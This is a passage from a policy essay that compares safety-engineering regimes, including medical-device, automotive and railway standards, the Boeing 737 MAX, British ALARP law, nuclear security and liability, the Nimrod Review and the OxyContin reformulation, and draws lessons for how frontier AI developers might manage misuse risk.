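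Manufacturers may have little guidance on handling deliberate misuse, even when it falls within their duties. Agarwal (2023), in *ISO 14971 Fundamentals*, points out that companies commonly handle misuse with a separate usability standard, IEC 62366-1. Its methods cover correct use and honest mistakes. They can help a company identify "abnormal use", in which someone knowingly departs from the instructions, but they don't explain how to assess or reduce the resulting risk. Agarwal's example is surgical mesh. Surgeons were using it increasingly in breast operations, although the US Food and Drug Administration had not cleared or approved any mesh for that purpose. The agency doesn't regulate the practice of medicine, and the surgeons were exercising professional judgement. The manufacturer still has to consider such use under ISO 14971, but it has little control over it, because mesh makers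 have nothing like the restricted-distribution programmes that limit access to certain medicines.

Once the manufacturer has reduced the risks, it checks each residual risk against its criteria. If a risk doesn't meet them and further reduction isn't practicable, the manufacturer may argue that the medical benefit outweighs the risk. Business advantages don't count as benefits. High-frequency surgical equipment, for example, sometimes burns patients even when it conforms to its product standard, but the BIS guidance concludes that its benefit outweighs this risk. Under the guidance, manufacturers also consider whether patients could get the same benefit from something less risky. Some AI developers instead cite an equally dangerous rival as a reason to release a model. A device maker may also compare its product with similar ones on the market, but it has to show a medical benefit as well.

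The manufacturer must then evaluate all the residual risks together. It has to rely on expert judgement rather than add up the numbers, because the harms differ in kind and some probabilities are little better than guesses. Evaluating the risks together can reveal problems that separate assessments miss. For example, one instruction might forbid staff to leave an unconscious patient unattended, while another tells them to stand behind a screen during X-rays. Each makes sense alone, but staff may be unable to follow both. This evaluation still covers only one device, so it does not show how to handle effects that add up across many AI developers.

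Next, the manufacturer must tell users about significant residual risks. Van Vroonhoven distinguishes this disclosure from safety information, such as an instruction to wear gloves, which is a way to reduce risk. Disclosure describes what can happen even when everyone does everything right, such as blood in the urine after shock-wave treatment for kidney stones. It lets a doctor choose another treatment if the risk is too high for a particular patient. Disclosure can transfer the decision to accept a risk only if it reaches the people who bear the risk or someone acting for them. The victim of an AI-assisted fraud does not get to make that decision, however candid the developer's documentation is.

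The manufacturer's duties continue after sale. It must actively collect information from users, suppliers and public reports about similar products, rather than wait for complaints. If it finds a new hazard, or a risk that is no longer acceptable, it must reassess the device and may have to act on units already in use. A safer technology can also prompt a review. The ISO guidance suggests limited monitoring for familiar devices and more elaborate monitoring, including clinical follow-up studies, for innovative ones. By that reasoning, a frontier model would need extensive monitoring, and a developer that hosts its own model can see much more of how people use its product than a syringe maker can.

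### Driver assistance under ISO 21448

Misuse is a particular problem for car makers because drivers tend to pay less attention as a driver-assistance system gets better. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that such a system can cause even when no part of it has broken, a field known as "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). For example, a camera can work as designed and still fail to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky.

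The standard sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the maker knows about them. The maker must reduce the risk in the hazardous situations it knows about and search for others through analysis, simulation and road tests. It can release the system once it can argue that the remaining risk is not unreasonable, and it must keep monitoring the system on the road.

ISO 21448 divides foreseeable misuse into direct and indirect misuse. Direct misuse can itself trigger dangerous behaviour, as when a driver turns on a motorway system in a city street with junctions the system cannot handle. Indirect misuse makes the driver less able to deal with danger, as when someone watches a film and doesn't notice the car drifting out of its lane. If the car cannot prevent foreseeable indirect misuse, or detect it and limit the consequences, the standard treats this as a shortcoming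 of the car. The maker therefore has to consider measures such as a camera that checks where the driver is looking, and cannot rely on a warning in the manual to stay alert.

ISO 21448 excludes "feature abuse", or deliberate acts that clearly violate the intended use. Hanging a weight on the steering wheel to defeat the sensor that checks for hands probably counts, although this behaviour is easy to predict once shops sell weights for the purpose. The standard also excludes hacking, which ISO/SAE 21434 covers. Car makers therefore have detailed methods for dealing with inattentive drivers and hackers, but much less for dealing with owners who deliberately defeat a safeguard.

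### How component makers pass on conditions

The maker of a chip or sensor may not know what its customers will build with it, and the same is true of a developer that sells access to a general-purpose model. Safety engineers deal with this by having the component maker write down the conditions under which its safety claims hold. The integrator, the company that builds the component into a larger system, then has to show that its system meets those conditions.

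IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, calls this document a safety manual. It describes what the component does, how it can fail and how often, what limits apply to its use, and what testing it needs. The limits and testing can matter as much as the quality of the component. Suppose a controller for an emergency shut-off valve develops a hidden dangerous fault at a rate λ of one per million hours, and the plant tests and repairs it every T hours. On average a fault goes unnoticed for half that interval, so the probability that the valve fails when the plant needs it is about λT/2. With a test every year (8,760 hours), this is 0.44%, which falls within the standard's second safety level (0.1% to 1%). If the plant tests the same controller only every five years, the probability rises to about 2.2%, which meets only the lowest level.

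ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electronic faults, has a procedure for a "safety element out of context", a component developed without a particular vehicle in mind. The component's maker assumes safety requirements and designs to them. A chip maker might assume, for instance, that the rest of the braking system will react within 10 milliseconds when the chip reports an error. The car maker must check this assumption against its own design. If its brakes need 50 milliseconds, it has to change the brakes, get the chip changed, or show that the delay is harmless.

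The European railway signalling standard, EN 50129, has the strictest record-keeping of the three. A supplier's safety case must list its "safety-related application conditions", such as a temperature limit or a maintenance schedule. Anyone who builds on that safety case must either show that the new system fulfils each condition or copy the condition into the new safety case for the next company. Any conditions still unfulfilled at the end pass to the railway that operates the equipment, so somebody is answerable for each condition at every stage.

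An integrator that changes the product may take on much more responsibility. Under ISO 14971, a company that modifies a medical device or changes its intended use should count as the manufacturer of the modified device if it offers the device under its own name and is not acting for the original maker. A similar rule for AI would place heavier duties on a deployer that retrains a model for medical advice than on one that uses it as supplied. AI developers already impose conditions on customers in their terms of use, but they do not currently supply component safety cases. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) says customers would find these useful.

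### The Boeing 737 MAX

A condition of use does little good if people cannot meet it or never hear of it. On October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, and on March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa. The crashes killed 346 people. Both times, a false reading from a single sensor activated flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

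Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at steep nose-up angles. In its safety assessment, Boeing considered a false activation but assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and begin to counter it within about four seconds. US rules require stronger protection against failures with worse consequences, and they don't allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe. Since Boeing expected pilots to recover, it classed a false activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", which allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor. Boeing had in effect used the pilots' expected reaction in place of a second sensor, the reverse of Guide 51's order.

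The US National Transportation Safety Board examined this assumption in a September 2019 report. Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator that reproduced the unwanted tail movement but not the sensor failure that would cause it. In the real flights, the bad sensor also made the control column shake and set off airspeed and altitude warnings. The crews had to diagnose the fault amid several alarms, and they did not respond as Boeing had assumed. A month later, the final report by Indonesia's accident investigators found that the assumption was wrong even though it was consistent with industry guidelines.

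The assumption had some basis. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. But the design was safe only if practically every crew could cope, including crews without a third pilot. Boeing also had evidence that even an expert could be too slow. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in September 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session and had judged the result catastrophic.

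The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of its checking of Boeing's work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. Some of these employees knew about the ten-second result, and the committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared it with the FAA. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently, partly because Boeing had spread the information over several documents. During development, Boeing had raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the tail at one time from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The FAA group responsible for pilot training set its requirements without knowing about the software's expanded role.

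Boeing didn't pass the condition on to its customers either. It left MCAS out of the pilots' manual and worked to avoid a simulator training requirement. According to the House committee, it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if such training was required. The airlines did not know that the aircraft's safety depended on their pilots reacting in time. Under a rule like the railways', each airline would have had to show that its pilots could do so.

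After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA again relied on information, reminding pilots of an existing procedure for a runaway tail control while Boeing worked on new software. An FAA analysis in December 2018 estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying, accepting the risk on behalf of passengers who did not know about the estimate. The Ethiopian crew followed part of the procedure and switched off the electric motor that moved the tail, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand. Boeing later agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion in a settlement with the US Department of Justice, including $500 million for the victims' families.

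The FAA grounded the MAX after the second crash and cleared it to fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares two sensors and can activate only once for each event, and pilots must train in a simulator for a false activation. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that limits how much checking the FAA can delegate. The FAA itself must review and validate the assumptions about how people will behave before manufacturers' employees may approve a critical system on its behalf.

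## Written rules for hazardous industries: nuclear power, offshore oil and defence

An accident at a nuclear plant or an oil platform can kill many people at once, including people who were never the operator's customers. Governments therefore go further than product standards by naming who must reduce the risk and often requiring a regulator's permission before work starts. In nuclear power, they also decide in advance who pays for the damage.

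### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law rests on the phrase "reasonably practicable", which judges interpreted after a death in a coal mine. According to NEBOSH Revision's *Case Law* (2011), a miner named Edwards died when an unsupported section of an underground road gave way. Other sections had timber supports, but the National Coal Board argued that supporting every road would cost too much for the risk. His widow sued and won. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), Lord Justice Asquith wrote that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner escapes liability only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the money, time and trouble.

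The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 applied the same phrase to almost every employer, to protect the public as well as employees. Engineers call the result ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable". Breaking the duty is a crime, and the accused has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

Unlike Hand's formula, ALARP can require a precaution that costs much more than the harm it prevents. Suppose a chemical plant has a 2 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 250 residents, and a better shut-off system would halve that chance for 40 years. On average, the system would prevent 0.1 deaths (1/100,000 × 250 × 40). At £2 million per death prevented, roughly the value British officials use, the benefit is £200,000. The system costs £500,000, so Hand's formula would not require it.

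UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a pipeline industry draft summarising the regulator's view, compares the ratio of cost to benefit (2.5 here) with a "disproportion factor". The company may refuse the measure only if the ratio is higher than the factor. No law sets the factor. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, cites figures that a former head of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) once suggested at a public inquiry. He suggested up to 3 for risks to workers, and for risks to the public about 2 when the risk is low and about 10 when it is high. With a factor of 2, the plant would have to spend up to £400,000 and could decline the system, but with a factor of 10 the limit would be £2 million and the plant would have to install it. The result also depends on the value assigned to a life.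 Some researchers argue for a value about ten times higher, which would justify the system even under Hand's formula.

Inspectors rarely need this arithmetic. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that they usually compare a company's precautions with recognised good practice. Where a technology is too new to have any, the company applies the nearest good practice, then considers what more it could do, and is expected to do it unless it can justify not doing so. A frontier AI developer would have to make most of its case this second way. HSE also warns its staff that a standard does not become compulsory just because a few employers have adopted it. If one developer checked its customers' identities, its rivals would not automatically have to do the same, at least until a regulator had assessed the practice and recognised it as good.

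ONR also applies the same test to every company, whatever its resources. Under the same rule, an AI developer too poor to pay damages would have to take the same precautions as its richest rival.

### Reducing a risk and accepting it

A company can do everything reasonably practicable and still leave a risk that is too high. British regulators class risks as unacceptable, tolerable or broadly acceptable. The Health and Safety Executive has long set the upper limit of tolerable risk at about a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. It regards a risk below about 1 in a million per year as broadly acceptable. The Office for Nuclear Regulation treats a risk's category as a separate question from whether the operator has reduced it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). An operator that has met this legal duty may still face demands for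 urgent action if the risk remains too high. The operator may also have needed to reduce a risk further even though it was small enough for the regulator to leave alone.

So the operator reduces the risk, and the regulator applies a view of what society will tolerate. But ONR believes it cannot lawfully weigh the need for decarbonisation or for "keeping the lights on". The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) promises a law that would let ONR consider climate, growth and national security. AI developers often cite similar benefits, such as faster medical research or a lead over a rival country. British nuclear regulation has so far excluded such national benefits from decisions about whether a plant is safe enough.

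The requirement for gross disproportion is disputed. SHP, a health and safety magazine, points out that *Edwards* was a civil injury claim that predates the 1974 Act. The law firm Burges Salmon quotes a later judgment, *Quantum v Baker*, which called the test an "unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute. A government taskforce recommended in November 2025 that nuclear companies should instead do what is proportionate to the risk. In its March 2026 response, the UK government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry. It complained that regulators aim to keep the public's annual radiation dose from a nuclear site to 0.02 millisieverts, although the average person in Britain receives 2.6 from all sources. Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported an outside assessment that some of the promised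 clarifications of risk were more than 90 days late.

The United States may abandon its closest equivalent. *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) describes a proposal by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to drop the requirement that radiation doses be "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are already below the legal limits. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist, told Brumfiel that the idea was fair but in practice had forced companies into ever stricter measures.

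That is a weakness in any duty to reduce risk that sets no level at which reductions can stop. But the complaint is about radiation doses that are already tiny and that physicists can measure precisely. It is much weaker when applied to a young industry whose worst risks nobody can yet measure and which may still lack cheap precautions.

### Duty holders and the offshore safety case

In British law, the duty holder is the company or person who must reduce a risk. The underlying rule, set out in the UK government's working principles for the nuclear industry, is that those who create risks are responsible for managing them. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), duty holders need to assess only risks that are reasonably foreseeable and within their "control or influence". These include dangers that start outside the company, if the company can do something about them.

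The word "influence" extends the duty to hazards that an operator can't prevent but can act on. A nuclear operator can't prevent a storm surge, but it can build a sea wall, so its duty covers flooding. Similarly, an AI developer can't change a fraudster's intentions, but it can close the fraudster's account. The developer's duty would therefore cover misuse of a model it hosts, as far as it can act. With an open-weight model, the duty would apply mostly to the decision to publish.

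Offshore, the duty holder is the operator of a production platform or the owner of a mobile drilling rig. The present rules follow the Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 men in the North Sea in 1988. On the evening of July 6, the night crew started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded, and the fire then burst the high-pressure gas pipelines connecting Piper Alpha to other platforms. After the first explosion, two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil into a shared pipeline, which helped feed the fire.

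Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster, reported in 1990. The Department of Energy had promoted oil production while also regulating its safety, and one of its inspectors had visited the platform weeks before the disaster without finding the critical faults. Cullen recommended that HSE take over safety regulation and that every operator submit a safety case. From the early 1990s, regulations required operators to submit a safety case and have HSE accept it.

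In an offshore safety case, the operator has to identify every hazard that could cause a major accident, assess the risks, and show that it has controlled them as the law requires, which for most risks means reducing them to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). It also has to show that its management system is adequate, including its control of contractors, and that it has arrangements for audits and for independent checks of safety-critical equipment. Cullen particularly stressed the need for a temporary refuge where the crew could survive a fire long enough to escape, because many of those who died on Piper Alpha had waited in the accommodation block for orders that never came.

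The operator must review the case at least every five years and get HSE's agreement to major changes. It also commits an offence if it departs from the procedures the case describes. HSE "accepts" the case rather than approving the platform, wording meant to leave responsibility for safety with the operator. Acceptance in effect allows the operator to go ahead, but HSE does not take over the duty to reduce the risk.

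The rules are weaker on risks that several companies create together. ONR expects neighbouring nuclear sites to consider the dangers they pose to each other, but each has to justify its own precautions, and neither can count the other's costs. According to the UK government, nuclear duty holders also don't have to consider how their precautions affect other companies' programmes. The government plans to have the Ministry of Defence manage risk across all defence nuclear work and the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority do the same for civil clean-up. Those bodies already fund or direct the sites, but no public body has similar authority over competing AI developers.

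### Risk acceptance by rank

The US military requires a named official to accept each residual risk. Its system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, grades a hazard by severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and by probability, from improbable to frequent, then uses a matrix to combine the two grades into a risk level. According to AcqNotes, a reference site on defence procurement, a separate Department of Defense instruction sets out who may accept each level. Slides from a National Defense Industrial Association conference (NDIA, 2014) quote the instruction's November 2013 version. The examples in the table use the standard's suggested probabilities over the life of one item, such as an aircraft.

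| Risk level | Example | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| High | Fatal accident, chance of 1 in 1,000 or more | Component Acquisition Executive, a service's top procurement official |
| Serious | Fatal accident, chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million | Program Executive Officer, who oversees a group of programmes |
| Medium | Fatal accident, chance below 1 in a million | Program manager |
| Low | Minor injury, chance below 1 in 100 | Program manager |

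Budgets and delivery dates tempt a program manager to accept a dangerous fault, so the rule has someone else make the gravest decisions. For high and serious risks, a representative of the people who will use the equipment must also formally agree, according to the extract from the standard on AcqNotes.

Somebody has to accept a risk before anyone is exposed to it. According to NDIA slides on the policy, the acceptance is valid only for a given configuration of the system, used in a given way and place. If accidents in service show that the risk is higher than the engineers thought, somebody has to accept the revised risk. An AI developer working to this rule would need a new signature when it gave an unchanged model access to a web browser or a bank's payment system.

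For software, the standard bases the required amount of analysis and testing on how much control the software has and how bad the consequences could be, instead of how likely the software is to fail. If software can cause a catastrophe with no human able to intervene, and the programme skips some of the required work, the standard classifies the resulting risk as high, and only the most senior official can accept it.

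The scheme depends on honest risk grading. A manager who calls a fatal fault "improbable" keeps the decision on whether to accept the risk, much as Boeing avoided a second sensor by classing a false MCAS activation as "major". The user representative speaks for soldiers and pilots, but nobody in the procedure represents other people at risk, such as families living under the flight path.

### Which attackers a nuclear operator must stop

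US nuclear rules divide responsibility for guarding against deliberate harm between the operator and the state. In the 1960s an opponent of two planned reactors at Turkey Point in Florida argued that they should be able to withstand an attack from Cuba. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, responded in 1967 with the rule that is now 10 CFR 50.13. Under this rule, a company seeking a reactor licence need not design against attacks by "an enemy of the United States", whether a foreign government or another person. The commission reasoned that national defence is the military's job and that no practical reactor could survive every weapon a state might use. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1968.

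The operator must still defend the plant against a "design basis threat" defined by the regulator, the NRC. For power reactors, the public rule describes this threat as radiological sabotage and lists well-trained attackers with automatic weapons and explosives, vehicle bombs, attacks by water, computer attacks and help from an insider. The number of attackers and other details are secret. The NRC has said that the design basis threat is the largest threat against which a private security force could reasonably defend, so in practice the limit of the operator's duty depends more on what the attackers can do than on who sent them.

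This creates a risk that the operator's budget will influence how the regulator defines the threat. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the NRC's revision of the threat. NRC staff had removed some weapons from a draft after the industry objected, and the auditors concluded that the process created at least the appearance of industry influence.

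Testing the defences matters as much as defining the threat. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the NRC has run mock attacks on power plants since 1991 but will phase out the exercises it leads by 2028. Operators will then run them while NRC staff watch. In June the NRC (2026) also proposed a wider revision of its security rules, which it said would make them more efficient. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) argues that the proposal would let owners dramatically weaken their protection against terrorists. An operator that designs its own test has an interest in passing it, whichever side is right about the proposal.

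After September 11, 2001, the NRC had to decide whether operators should defend against hijacked airliners. It left aircraft out of the design basis threat, relying on airport security and the armed forces to stop them, and a federal appeals court upheld that choice in 2009. That year the NRC also adopted 10 CFR 50.150, which requires designers of new reactors to analyse the impact of a large commercial aircraft. They must include features that would keep the core cooled or the containment intact, and protect the spent fuel, with little reliance on plant staff. Existing plants had to prepare equipment and procedures for cooling the fuel after a fire or explosion had destroyed a large part of the site, but they did not have to rebuild.

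The aircraft rule separates preventing an attack from limiting its damage, which may be the most useful idea here for AI. An operator that can't stop a plane can still design a building to survive the impact. Similarly, a developer that can't guarantee keeping a hostile intelligence service out of its network could still divide its systems so that one break-in doesn't give the attacker a model's complete weights. A rule modelled on 50.13 would not require the developer to defeat a state, but it would be reasonable only if a government had agreed to take on that part of the defence.

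### Emergency plans outside the fence

If a reactor releases radioactive material, the operator can't close a motorway or order a town to evacuate. Since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, a US plant has needed emergency plans for the surrounding area as well as for the site. For large reactors, these cover the area within about 10 miles, where people might breathe in radioactive material, and within about 50 miles, where it might contaminate food. State and local governments would carry out most of the off-site plan. The Federal Emergency Management Agency reviews it, and the NRC decides whether the preparations as a whole are good enough for a licence.

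In 1983, Suffolk County on Long Island concluded that it could not safely evacuate residents around the Shoreham nuclear plant and declined to take part in any emergency plan. New York's governor supported the county. The utility, which had nearly finished the plant, wrote its own plan that relied on company employees. The NRC then changed its rules so that it could assume local officials would respond in a real emergency, whatever they had said beforehand. The plant received its full-power licence in April 1989, but the utility had already agreed to close it. Shoreham cost around $6 billion and never sold power commercially, and electricity customers paid for much of it.

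The Shoreham nuclear plant shows what can happen when a safety argument depends on people who have not agreed to do their part. The utility could say that the county would help, but that was the county's decision, and the dispute came after the utility had spent most of the money. An AI developer depends on outsiders in the same way if its safety argument relies on banks catching fraud or health agencies spotting an engineered outbreak, and it would do better to ask them first.

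These rules are also being revised. In July the NRC (2026) proposed a large package of changes to reactor licensing, oversight and siting. The package also covers emergency preparedness, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*. At the end of October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a narrower rule on reusing government test data as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the 2025 presidential order that led to these proposals.

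### Who pays for a nuclear accident

Most countries with nuclear power decide in advance who pays for an accident. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, the operator alone is liable to victims, whether or not it was careless. This rule, which lawyers call channelling, means that victims don't have to prove which supplier made a faulty part, and suppliers don't need insurance against a meltdown. The operator can generally recover money only from a supplier whose contract allows it or from an individual who meant to cause the damage. The operator must also carry insurance or other financial security for its liability.

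Kierans and colleagues note that nuclear operators are liable for harm by third parties when their security is inadequate, and argue that AI companies should likewise be liable for downstream harm even if somebody else misuses the system. The nuclear liability conventions are stricter, because they make the operator liable to victims of sabotage even if its security was good. But they exempt the operator from liability for damage caused by armed conflict, hostilities, civil war or insurrection. The US compensation scheme also excludes acts of war, so the limit 50.13 places on the operator's duty to reduce risk roughly matches the limit on who pays for the damage.

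Most countries that channel liability to the operator also limit it. The revised Paris Convention, in force since January 2022, sets the operator's liability at €700 million or more. Countries that have also joined the revised Brussels Supplementary Convention add public money from the country where the plant is, up to a total of €1.2 billion, and then money from all the member states, up to a total of €1.5 billion. The revised Vienna Convention has a lower minimum of 300 million special drawing rights (roughly $400 million), a unit based on a basket of major currencies. Britain is raising its operators' limit in steps to €1.2 billion. Burges Salmon explains that very low-risk nuclear material falls outside the British scheme and is covered by ordinary liability law.

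The United States belongs to neither the Paris nor the Vienna Convention. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, a victim may sue a supplier as well as the operator, but the operator's cover pays for both. That cover has two layers:

- Each site buys $500 million of private insurance.
- If an accident costs more, every large reactor in the country contributes up to about $158 million, plus 5% for legal costs, in instalments of no more than about $25 million a year.

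With around 95 reactors in the pool, the total comes to a little over $16 billion, which is the limit on liability. Congress has promised to take whatever further action it thinks necessary to compensate the public, but has not committed a particular sum. In 2024 it extended the scheme to the end of 2065. The insurers paid about $71 million after Three Mile Island, and no accident has reached the second layer.

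Critics call the cap a subsidy. An operator that doesn't have to pay for the worst accidents pays too little for insurance, its electricity looks cheaper than it is, and it has less reason to prevent those accidents. The size of the subsidy depends almost entirely on how likely such accidents are. If an accident cost $200 billion, the cap would leave about $184 billion uncovered. At a chance of one in a million per reactor each year, the subsidy is worth $184,000 a year, which is tiny for a plant with sales of several hundred million dollars. At one in 10,000, it is worth $18.4 million. In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office estimated the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor per year.

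Defenders reply that unlimited liability would be worth little to victims, because a bankrupt company can't pay. Japan sets no limit, yet after the Fukushima disaster of 2011 the government had to finance compensation that has since passed 10 trillion yen. The American pool guarantees far more money than most single operators could raise, and victims of a major release don't have to prove fault. The pool also gives every operator a financial interest in the others' safety. After Three Mile Island the industry set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which is the subject of political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*.

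The reply makes a stronger case on compensation than on prevention. The owner of a reactor that causes an accident pays only about one ninety-fifth of the second layer, and the threat of losing the plant probably does more to keep the owner careful. For AI, a pool would help compensate victims who can trace their harm to one of its members. Kierans and colleagues also suggest that a cap could reward developers for adopting strict safety standards and documenting them. But the price would be difficult to set, because estimates for reactors draw on decades of operation at hundreds of plants, and there is no comparable record for catastrophes caused by frontier models.

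### The Nimrod Review

On September 2, 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before, that was meant to find hazards of this kind. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, spent nearly two years investigating for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009.

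Fuel had most probably escaped during refuelling and reached a very hot air duct. Modifications made over many years, including the one that allowed the aircraft to refuel in flight, had put fuel and the duct close together. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up the safety case for the Ministry of Defence, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The safety case covered the area where the fire started but rated the danger far too low. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", while giving its customer the impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ endorsed the work without having read BAE's reports.

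All three organisations assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for documents that merely rubber-stamp a conclusion. In this case it also hid warnings. A hot-air duct had burst on another Nimrod in 2004, but nobody used the incident to re-examine the assumptions in the safety case.

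A formal letter named the leader of the ministry's Nimrod team as the person responsible for airworthiness. But he also had to find savings at a time of deep cuts, and he left the safety case to a subordinate without checking the work properly. The subordinate relied on BAE, and the ministry was reassured by QinetiQ. Each party could point to another that had supposedly checked. The review criticised ten individuals by name, but it put much of the blame on years of reorganisation and cost-cutting that had diluted responsibility for safety.

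Haddon-Cave wanted clearer responsibility, and a regulator independent of the people who buy and fly aircraft. The ministry created the Military Aviation Authority in April 2010 and placed the duty to control risk to life in the chain of command. Each type of aircraft now has duty holders at three levels, typically a station or force commander, a more senior officer, and the head of the service. They are personally answerable for keeping the risk tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and must refer a risk to the level above when they can't. A commander who thinks an aircraft is too dangerous can stop it flying, a power that a project manager holding a letter of responsibility did not have in the same way. Engineers in the procurement organisation still answer for the safety of the design.

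Haddon-Cave's review proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that the people writing them would look for danger rather than reassurance. Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence later considered the idea and rejected it. The review also advised keeping the documents short and having the people who operate the system write them, so that contractors would not do the thinking. Civil nuclear power evidently still has problems with both length and reliance on contractors. In March 2026 the UK government complained that the sector's safety cases are excessively detailed, and promised concise ones that duty holders own and understand, in place of documents that consultancies write "to tick boxes for regulators".

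## Natural experiments: what happened when misuse was designed against

A company that makes its product harder to misuse may not reduce harm, because people can switch to something just as dangerous. Safety standards require manufacturers to design against foreseeable misuse but contain little information on how often this works. The best evidence comes from natural experiments, in which a company or government changes a product for a whole population and researchers compare what happened with what would probably have happened without the change.

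### How researchers estimate the effect

The simplest approach is to compare the years before and after the change. If deaths from a drug fall by 30% after its maker alters the pill, the new pill may be the reason. But deaths may already have been falling, the police may have shut the clinics that sold the drug, or coroners may have changed how they fill in death certificates. Researchers can account for an existing trend by projecting it forward and measuring the gap between the projection and the actual figures, but this doesn't separate the effect of the new pill from the effects of other events in the same year.

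Comparing regions helps researchers separate the new pill's effect from those of events that affect the whole country. Suppose heroin deaths rise by 3 per 100,000 people in states where many people misused the old pill, and by 1 in states where few did. Cheaper heroin nationwide would push up both figures, so it can't explain the difference, and researchers attribute the extra 2 deaths to the new pill. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that heroin deaths would have followed the same trend in both groups of states without the new pill. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the trends matched before the change.

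Either method can still mislead if researchers count only harm from the redesigned product, because anyone who switched to a substitute then looks like a success.

### The reformulation of OxyContin

OxyContin is an opioid painkiller that releases its dose over 12 hours. People who misused it often crushed the pill to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, replaced the pill with one that is hard to crush or dissolve. In national surveys, misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% over the next four years. But heroin deaths, which had been fairly steady for a decade, rose from 1.0 per 100,000 people in 2010 to 3.4 in 2014.

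Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, tested whether the new pill caused the rise. Every state got it at the same time, so they had no untouched state to compare with. They used the fact that some states had far more misuse to lose. In 2004–2009 the share of people misusing OxyContin ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. Their basic model is

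Yₛₜ = αₛ + γₜ + δₜMₛ + εₛₜ

where Yₛₜ is heroin deaths per 100,000 in state s and year t, αₛ captures lasting differences between states, γₜ captures whatever happened nationally that year, Mₛ is the state's earlier rate of misuse, and εₛₜ is the unexplained remainder. The number of interest is δₜ, the extra deaths in year t that go with each additional percentage point of earlier misuse.

Before the reformulation, δₜ was close to zero every year, but it began to climb in 2011. By 2013, in a version of the model with more controls, each extra point of earlier misuse went with 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000. It also went with a 0.8-point larger fall in OxyContin misuse. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 for each point of misuse that the new pill removed.

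Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, reached a similar conclusion from the timing. They tested each month from 2009 to 2011 as a possible turning point and picked the one with the clearest break in trend. The break came in August 2010 for prescriptions of oxycodone, OxyContin's active ingredient, and in September 2010 for heroin deaths. None of the seven other opioids they checked showed a significant downturn in that quarter, which counts against a general tightening of opioid prescribing as the explanation.

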